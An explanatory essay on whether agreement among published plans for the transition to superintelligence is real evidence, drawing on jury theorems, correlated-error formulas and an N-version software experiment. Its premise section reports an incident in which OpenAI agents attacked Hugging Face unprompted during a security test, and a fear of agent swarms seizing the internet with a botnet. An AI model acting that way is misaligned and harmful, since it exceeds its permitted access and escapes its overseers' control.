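# Shared authors and shared ideas as a source of error in plans for the transition to superintelligent AI

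## The published plans and the claims they share

A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world should get from today's artificial intelligence to superintelligence, or avoid it. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since 2024, research institutes, AI companies, groups of scientists and writers on national security have published about ten prominent plans. Their authors disagree about most of what a government would have to decide, including whether to permit superintelligence at all, who should build it and how to deal with China. Yet many of them start from the same premises about how quickly AI will improve and how hard it will be to control, which raises the question of whether agreement among rivals is a reason to trust those premises.

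Two more terms recur in the plans. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Once a system can do a researcher's job, a company can run thousands of copies of it to help design a better successor, which then speeds up the next round. A plan is end-to-end if it covers the path from now to a stated end state, which fewer of the plans do than their titles suggest.

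### What the plans recommend

The most restrictive plans would forbid superintelligence for a long time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, drafted an international agreement in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute anyone may use to train a model. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a ban of about twenty years while countries build institutions able to oversee the technology. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

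Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is at the other end and urges the United States to build superintelligence first. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh cites it as his example of "dominance", the strategy in which one country gains a large lead, uses the lead for safety work, shares limited capabilities with allies and deters everyone else.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both approaches. They oppose a moratorium, arguing that militaries want the same hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. MIRI's draft includes monitoring, so the verification objection applies more to voluntary pauses than to MIRI's plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* also opposes a US "Manhattan Project", arguing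 that satellites would easily spot the site, that rivals could attack it, and that China would not wait passively for either an American monopoly or an American accident. Its alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff modelled on nuclear deterrence in which any state that tries to gain dominance risks sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. It also proposes investment in domestic chip manufacturing and controls to keep chips from terrorists.

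In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, a forecast with two bad endings, extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed it in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which recommends a course of action they call Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027*, lays out the steps. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. The two countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human minds, and have those systems work on making superintelligence safe. Superintelligence follows in about 2040.

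In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he wanted to "begin making a battle plan" against the risks. By September, his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turned to legislation. According to Common Dreams, one of its proposals is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states would build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

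OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote the post. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces it to an essay that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. The post asks the industry to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to let capabilities cross each successive threshold only after developers show that their safeguards are sufficient. It proposes measuring capabilities by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests.

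Two documents are older and narrower. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists asked for far more safety research and for rules that tighten as capabilities grow. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers technical defences against misuse of AI and against AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at about the human level on most tasks.) The research organisation RAND has argued for keeping options open. That strategy has no row in the table below because it commits to no single path or end state.

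| Plan | Authors and date | Recommended path | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing Extreme AI Risks* | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024 | More safety research; rules that tighten with capability | None stated |
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | A US government project that stays ahead of China | Superintelligence under American leadership |
| *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues, October 2024 | Prohibition for about 20 years, then international oversight | Powerful AI that humans control |
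| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 | Deterrence by sabotage; chip security; domestic industry | A standoff in which no state gains a monopoly |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Google DeepMind researchers, April 2025 | Technical safeguards inside the developer | None stated |
| MIRI's international agreement | MIRI researchers, November 2025 | A treaty that caps training compute | No superintelligence until people know how to build it safely |
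| *AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 and July 2026 | A US–China deal on chips, then a pause at top-human level | Superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Essays of 2026 | Amodei, January to November 2026 | Slower development, outside evaluators, export controls | Powerful AI with democracies in the lead; no final arrangement |
| *People must remain in control of the future* | OpenAI, November 2026 | Shared thresholds with proof of safeguards | Superintelligence within limits that society sets |

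The company documents are weakest on end states. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi argues that most AI executives reject handing power over to AI systems but offer nothing better. He is not a neutral judge, since he thinks nobody should build superintelligence, but the company documents give him some support. OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and does not describe how society would decide.

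### Four premises

The speed claim is that automated AI research could bring superintelligence within years. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that one AI system does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and that its owner runs 10,000 copies. If all that labour yields even a tenfold speedup overall, a decade of progress takes one year. They use the tenfold figure as an illustration and do not derive it from data, and they do not say when the process would start. The AI Futures Project does give a date, writing in its announcement that without decisive action by the US and Chinese governments, superintelligence would arrive "in 2030, to be precise".

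Anthropic's dates have changed. After the Paris AI summit of early 2025, Anthropic expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* said it could be one or two years away or "considerably further out". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called it likely if existing trends held "for only a year or two longer". Part of the apparent agreement on timing comes from loose vocabulary. Aschenbrenner's date of 2027 is for AGI, Amodei's dates are for "powerful AI", and the AI Futures Project's 2030 is for superintelligence, so an author can accept one of these dates and doubt the others.

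The control claim is that such systems could escape human control and that no one yet knows how to prevent this reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim, writing that if people start a full-speed intelligence explosion with today's safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default", partly because nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. OpenAI adds that a system vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if its makers have aligned it perfectly with human intentions.

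Amodei's case rests more on events. In July 2026, during a security test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that a leading developer failed to control its existing agents, but weaker evidence for the control claim, which is about superintelligence. Amodei also qualifies that claim, since he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that he has to think so, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building at the frontier. That is a reason to give his optimism less weight, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. The AI Futures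 Project makes the more specific qualification that guarded data centres can hold AI systems at the level of top humans. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of the mechanisms would hold a true superintelligence.

The compute claim is that frontier AI needs so much compute, and so few hold it, that governments can govern AI through chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for frontier models, and Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei's June essay asked for tighter export controls.

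Plan A relies most on the compute claim and states its limits most clearly. It estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government that cheated with the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Chips and algorithms improve each year, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only a university's hardware. The deal would then stop working, so the pause has to end before that happens. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement thought this too hopeful, arguing that researchers who can still publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest machines. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, but gave no source. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gave the compute claim a public test in early 2025.

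The two-power claim is that the outcome depends mainly on the United States and China. It relies heavily on the compute claim. Astral Codex Ten argues that the few firms able to design or make AI chips are all in the United States, China or states dependent on them, so those two governments can settle the matter and the rest of the world can join as near-observers. If frontier AI needed far less hardware, a third country would matter much more. Amodei divides the world into democracies and authoritarian states, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China in particular while maintaining export controls.

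Hendrycks and colleagues only partly share the claim. Their examples of rivalry mostly involve the United States and China, but they call their approach the Multipolar Strategy and treat terrorists as a separate threat.

| Plan | Speed | Control | Compute | Two powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Managing Extreme AI Risks* | In part: this decade or the next | Yes | In part: monitoring of supercomputers | Absent |
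| *Situational Awareness* | Yes: AGI by 2027 | In part: unsolved but solvable | Yes: vast clusters decide the race | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes: would ban AI that rapidly improves AI | Yes | Yes: limits on training compute | In part: a treaty among many states |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | In part: "a decade of AI development into a year", undated | Yes: "highly likely and the default" | Yes: "a similar strategic weight" to uranium | In part: also "rogue actors" |
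| Google DeepMind | In part: plausible by 2030 | In part: layered safeguards | Absent as policy | Absent |
| MIRI | Yes, undated | Yes | Yes: caps on training | Yes: both lead the coalition |
| AI Futures Project | Yes: "in 2030, to be precise" | In part: top-human systems are containable | Yes, for a decade or two | Yes |
| Amodei | Yes: "everything is happening faster" | In part: "possible to build AI safely" | Yes: export controls | Yes |
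| OpenAI | In part: "as we approach superintelligence", undated | Yes: "may also be beyond our control" | Absent | Absent |

The blanks in the table do not show disagreement or support. OpenAI's post mentions neither China nor chips, but it is a short appeal to other developers, and DeepMind's paper covers only technical measures. All nine plans make the speed and control claims at least in part, though for each claim, four plans qualify or soften it. Two plans omit the compute claim and three omit the two-power claim, and the support for both comes mostly from authors who want governments to act.

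Shared premises can still lead to opposite recommendations. Parikh lists the conditions under which each type of plan would work. Dominance needs a large lead or AI that is easy to control, while a moratorium needs rivals who can make credible commitments and cannot easily cheat as compute gets cheaper. So two authors can both expect an intelligence explosion but recommend different plans because they disagree about whether states can verify a treaty or whether to trust Washington. The choice can be close even within a single team. In replies to readers, a Plan A author said that a much longer halt might be better than Plan A.

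Not everyone accepts the premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the speed claim. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly whatever laboratories invent. They favour making society resilient over restricting who may have the technology. They have since published a list of points on which they agree with *AI 2027* authors. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) disputes the more basic assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If Brock is right, phrases such as "smarter than humans in every way" lose much of their meaning, and so do limits based on a model's score.

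Other disagreements are about degree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Both think the situation calls for a plan. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has grown more alarmed. He wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that humanity may lose control of it.

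The agreement among the plans may show robustness, the support a claim gains when people reach it by several methods whose possible errors differ. For example, an executive who watches his own company's models and a strategist who reasons from nuclear history would have to make different mistakes to reach the same false premise. But the authors may instead have taken the premises from the same books, colleagues and forecasts. In that case, one mistake in a shared source would appear in every plan, and nine documents might be little more evidence than one. Either explanation would produce the agreement in the table above, so choosing between them requires knowing how each author came to hold the premises.

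## How much agreement between sources should count

The standard mathematical case for trusting agreement is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where the correct answer doesn't depend on what the voters think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions. Each voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. The voters must also be right or wrong independently, so that learning that one was right doesn't help predict whether another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

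A majority can be much more reliable than its individual members. Suppose each of eleven voters is independently right 60% of the time. The chance that at least six of them are right is the sum of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) for k from 6 to 11, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of eleven. It comes to 75%. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no track record shows whether the people writing transition plans are right more or less than half the time.

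A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not guarantee that their votes are independent, because they may all have heard the same lying witness. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared surroundings, such as a noisy room, among the common causes of correlated votes. The result is correlated error, a mistake that several sources make because they share a cause, such as a text, a dataset or a teacher. If one voter gets the answer wrong, the shared evidence was probably misleading, so the others probably got it wrong too.

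### Copying and shared premises

Suppose the eleven voters all copy one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time, on half of all questions, and judge separately as before on the other half. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right 60% of the time when the voters copy and 75% when they don't, which averages to 68%. Adding voters raises the 75% towards 100% but leaves the 60% unchanged, so the majority's overall accuracy can't exceed 80%.

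The pattern of copying matters as well as the amount. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, each voter decides separately, with a fixed probability, whether to copy an opinion leader. If the voters and the leader are each right 60% of the time on their own, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right as long as each voter copies less than one time in six. Above that rate, the majority repeats the leader's mistakes, so even a group of millions is right only as often as the leader. This happens even when the correlation between voters' errors, written ρ, is small. Here ρ runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Two voters who each copy one time in six both copy one time in 36, so ρ at the threshold is below 0.03.

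Krishna Ladha tied the problem to free speech in a 1992 paper on correlated votes. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, summarise his concern as a lack of free speech that makes votes depend on a few dominant schools of thought. In models of this kind, a growing group still approaches certainty of being right if the correlations are not too high, but more slowly than if the votes were independent. In an extreme case, the eleven voters belong to three schools of four, four and three members, and everyone votes with their school. Any two schools then make a majority, so the group is right 65% of the time, the same as if only three people had voted.

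Plans can also fail together because they rest on the same premise, even if nobody copied anybody. If six plans each have a 28% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.28^6, or about 0.05%, so a government that needs only one sound plan would almost certainly have one. But suppose all six depend on one premise, which has a 20% chance of being false, and each plan has a separate 10% chance of error even if the premise is true. Each plan is still wrong 28% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, but the chance that all six are wrong is 20%, about 400 times higher.

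Assessing each plan's reliability separately would not distinguish these two cases. Adding more plans of the same kind would hardly help, because they would protect only against the separate 10% errors. A seventh plan that did not depend on the premise would cut the chance of total failure from 20% to 10%, even if it had only a 50% chance of success.

### The effective number of sources

A simple formula condenses these effects. Suppose that n sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, which is how many independent sources would carry the same weight of evidence as the correlated ones at hand:

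n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten sources at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds 2.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors may have any joint distribution, with special attention to the normal (bell-curve) case. They found that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each extra source can fall very quickly, and a decision-maker who keeps consulting more dependent sources may still end up far short of perfect information.

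Adding an expert can even be worth nothing. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (1991) examines how much one more expert contributes when his errors correlate with those of the experts already consulted. If the second expert's typical error is twice as large as the first's and their errors correlate at 0.5, the best way to combine their estimates gives the second expert a weight of zero. A less careful author who draws on the same material as a better one can likewise add nothing.

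The formula applies to estimates, but the plans mostly endorse or reject claims, for which the natural tool is Bayes' rule. The rule works with odds, and a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, or a probability of 43%.

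Likelihood ratios also work for claims that a good judge usually gets wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel that can easily recognise that the climate will warm, but can hardly be expected to recognise that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. The AI Futures Project's date of 2030 for superintelligence is similarly precise. A forecaster who picks the right year 30% of the time, and any particular wrong year 3% of the time, is usually wrong, but the forecast still multiplies the odds on the chosen year by ten.

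Ten independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and raise a 20% prior above 99.9%. If the endorsements have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only about 1.82 independent endorsements. They then multiply the odds by 3^1.82, or about 7.4, and raise the probability to only about 65%. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation ρ | Ten sources count as | Limit for any number of sources | 20% prior after ten endorsements |
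|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit | Above 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 43% |

Most of the loss comes early. A correlation of 0.3, which might seem modest, removes nearly three-quarters of the sources.

This shortcut is exact when the sources' signals are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation, because the logarithm of the combined likelihood ratio is then the sum of the separate logarithms divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For yes-or-no verdicts it is only an approximation and can be far off. Suppose each of ten sources endorses a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 25% of the time, which again gives a ratio of 3. Half the time they all repeat one source, and half the time they judge separately, so any two verdicts correlate at 0.5. All ten endorse the claim with probability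 0.403 if it is true and 0.125 if it is false, a ratio of 3.2. Ten endorsements therefore raise the 20% prior to 45%, only slightly more than one endorsement would.

Copying produces unanimity, so a unanimous verdict is a sign that the sources copied. In this artificial model, two dissenters would make the case stronger, because an eight-to-two split could happen only if the sources had judged separately. Such a split would raise the probability that the majority is right above 99%.

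Unanimity counts for more under some other patterns of dependence. Suppose the evidence varies by degrees in how misleading it is, following a beta distribution, and the pairwise correlation is still 0.5. The ten endorsements then raise the prior to 70%. So the same value of ρ can give 45%, 65% or 70%, depending on how the sources came to be alike. Kaniovski (2008) reached a similar conclusion about juries. In one of his theorems, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy, and enlarging the jury can make it less accurate until it passes a certain size. In another, there is a family of cases where correlation has no effect on accuracy. For an example of lower accuracy, suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, with every pair correlated at 0.4 and no further dependence among the three. Their majority is right 59% of the time, slightly less often than any one of them alone.

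### When everyone has the same evidence

Asking people to think for themselves can, at least in principle, reduce copying. Dietrich and List studied a problem that remains even when jurors do this perfectly. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the truth influences each juror directly, as if each had found a separate clue at the crime scene. Real jurors all hear the same evidence, so the truth influences their votes only through that evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair misleads all twelve jurors.

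Dietrich and List illustrate the dependence between jurors' votes with an outside observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The observer will conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh once the observer knew the truth.

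To separate errors in interpreting the evidence from errors in the evidence itself, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with this observer, and the jurors interpret the evidence independently of one another. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance that its majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 100%, while the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. A large jury therefore corrects errors of interpretation but not errors in the evidence. In earlier models with opinion leaders or schools of thought, the majority usually still approached certainty of being right, only more slowly. In this model, misleading evidence limits the majority's accuracy however large the jury is.

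The same ceiling applies to how far a verdict should move an outsider. Let r be the prior probability of guilt, p₁ the chance that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and p₀ the chance that it points to innocence if the defendant is innocent. As the jury grows, the probability of guilt after a unanimous "guilty" vote approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r) × ((1 − p₀)/p₁))

If the prior probability of a claim is 20%, and the evidence points the right way 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, agreement between sources that share that evidence can raise the probability to at most 50%. To reach 95% from the same prior, the evidence would have to point the right way nearly 99% of the time. Dietrich and List note that even ten million unanimous jurors might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a jury that large, if each juror interprets the evidence correctly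 60% of the time, a 60% majority supports guilt as strongly as a unanimous one.

Adding people helps if each of them brings new evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of chemists who each run their own test on a liquid, though the liquid's acidity could still spoil every test. Nobody can run the decisive test of a claim about superintelligence, so authors have to interpret limited evidence about earlier systems. A tenth interpretation of that evidence can correct a misreading, but it can't show that the evidence itself is misleading.

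Simply counting conclusions also wastes evidence that a careful reader could recover. *Combining Overlapping Information* considers a decision-maker who must pool the opinions of experts who share some information. If ten experts have each read the same five studies and five others that none of the rest have read, all equally good, their errors correlate at 0.5 and an average of their estimates is worth about 18 studies. But together they have read 55. Someone who knew what the five shared studies found could subtract those findings from each expert's estimate and recover the full value of the other 50. The equivalent for the transition plans is to ask what each author knows beyond the common reading, which takes more work than counting endorsements but loses less information.

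### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers have debated the same problem for a layperson who must choose between experts. In 2001 Alvin Goldman argued against the idea that the layperson should side with the larger number. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, he argued, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence, just as a rumour becomes no more credible when another person repeats it.

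His proof uses likelihood ratios. When X and Y both believe a claim, the combined ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is how likely Y is to agree with X if the claim is true, divided by how likely Y is to agree if it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The second ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, but just as often when X is wrong as when X is right.

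Agreement from followers who can tell a good argument from a bad one is still some evidence. Suppose Y accepts 90% of X's true claims and 75% of X's false ones. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1.2, compared with 3 for an independent endorsement in the earlier example. It would take six such followers to match one independent source, even if each checked X's claims separately.

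Coady's reply, *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument. It calls this the "non-independence principle" and argues that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A copied belief can count as evidence. Suppose X is equally likely to be a real expert, who endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, or a fraud, who endorses claims at random. If you thought a claim had a 20% chance of being true, X's endorsement raises that to 37%. If you then learn that Y, who is four times as likely to follow an expert as a fraud, has chosen to follow X, the probability rises to 53%, although Y has never examined the claim.

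In this example, Y's choice of whom to trust is what counts as evidence. If you already knew that Y followed X, Y's agreement on this claim would add nothing, as Goldman held. Jennifer Lackey has also argued that the number of people who agree can matter. She distinguishes blind followers from people who depend on someone else's judgment but keep assessing that person's reliability and watch for reasons to doubt it.

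Much of the agreement among transition plans may come from deference, which means adopting someone's conclusion out of trust, without reworking the argument. An analyst who checks a forecaster's record before relying on it gives readers some evidence about the forecaster. Later authors add much less if they rely on the forecaster because the analyst did, and their number can grow quickly. A follower's agreement should therefore count, but only modestly, and only if the follower really chose whom to trust.

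In *Independent opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) shifted the focus from whether people follow one another to what causes their opinions. They distinguish four notions of independence and argue that which one applies depends on the causal network through which people interact and form their opinions. People who have never heard of each other can still be influenced by the same causes, so their opinions may not be independent even if none of them follows another.

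The encyclopedia describes a dilemma that arises when the causes of votes are considered. Votes are independent only after accounting for everything that influenced several voters, including any misleading evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, voters are more often wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's other assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid the dilemma by assuming only that voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally unhelpful ones. The majority's accuracy still rises with the size of the group, but only up to the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral. If they are helpful 70% of the time, neutral 10% and misleading 20%, the majority of even an unlimited number of voters is right only 75% of the time.

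Dietrich co-wrote the 2004 paper, the 2013 paper and the encyclopedia entry, the last two with Spiekermann, so the three are not independent support for this way of framing the problem. Independence matters little for the theorems, because readers can check the proofs, but it matters more for the four premises of the transition plans, which have no such proofs.

### Agreement that the truth causes

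Sources that are right may agree because they are responding to the same fact, and discounting their agreement for that reason would be a mistake. If ten chemists test a liquid separately and all find arsenic, their results are closely correlated, most likely because the liquid contains arsenic.

The relevant condition is conditional independence, which means that once you know whether a claim is true, learning one source's verdict gives you no information about another's. Suppose sources are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, on claims that are true half the time. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, and the ordinary correlation between their verdicts is 0.64. Using 0.64 as ρ in the formula would count ten of these sources as 1.5. The correct ρ is the correlation between verdicts given the truth, which is zero, so they count as ten. If all ten endorsed a claim with a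 20% prior, the mistake would put its probability at 87% when it should be almost certain.

A high rate of agreement among the plans therefore does not prove that they share errors. If AI really is about to speed up its own development, several authors could each notice this separately, and their documents would agree because the claim is true. The useful question, which comes from Goldman, is how likely each author would be to endorse the claim if it were false. An author who would have noticed the error and dissented is a separate source, even if he shares an employer with the others, but the endorsement of an author who would have repeated the claim regardless adds nothing to theirs.

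Shared reading may also make each author a better judge. If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time. If they instead pool what they know and reach a shared view that is right 80% of the time, they do better than by voting. Outsiders should then be 80% confident in that view and count it once. Discussion can also spread misleading evidence or a bad leader's opinion, but according to the encyclopedia, it should improve judgment in most cases.

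Measuring ρ requires questions whose answers are now known, because only those show which sources were wrong together. No record of such questions exists yet for superintelligence, but researchers have measured shared errors in software engineering and climate science, where separate teams have worked on the same problem.

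## Separate teams that made the same mistakes: software and climate models

Engineers guard against broken hardware by installing spare parts that do the same job. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a voting routine accepts the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 was running two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and it disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart.

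### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, in Virginia and California, 27 students each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

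Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million further cases, which they estimated was equal to about twenty years of real operation. They checked the outputs against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed on the same case about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Three or more should have failed together less than once, but they did so 704 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

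The students' location did not explain the shared failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. By chance alone, the two programs would probably have had no failures in common.

Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often, whereas independent failures would have made the improvement more than 600-fold. Yet the correlation between two programs' failures averaged only about 0.02, and the effective-number formula would count the 27 programs as about 18. That formula describes how well averaging reduces ordinary errors. A far smaller correlation is enough to remove most of the protection against a rare failure that hits several sources at once.

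### Why the programs failed together

The faults that only one program contained were mostly slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but fails at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Nobody had copied these mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused them. The students gave "surprisingly similar" answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

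Programs failed together even when their faults were different and lay in unrelated parts of the code. Knight and Leveson traced this to what the programs had to compute for particular inputs, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in detail. Hard inputs can make programs fail together more often than chance would predict, even if the programs fail independently on any given input. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, each program fails on 7% of the hard inputs, and no program ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails 0.07% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.0049% of the time, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs.

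Testing may increase the share of faults that separately written programs have in common. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggested one possible explanation, that compilers and tests catch random slips but leave common misconceptions. A later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), fits this, though its numbers are small. The UCLA team removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and only two of those faults were identical. Two of the 11 faults they found afterwards were also identical.

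### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, whereas real N-version development isolates teams under strict rules and tests their work more thoroughly. They also thought the program was too small for the versions to vary much. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and his group cited its own experiments as evidence.

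Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after they first presented the result. They wrote that their programs had been more reliable than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates, though they conceded that one of those studies may have used deliberately difficult inputs. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, compared with 6 for theirs, because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ. They also noted that one of their programmers, with more than ten years of professional experience, made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

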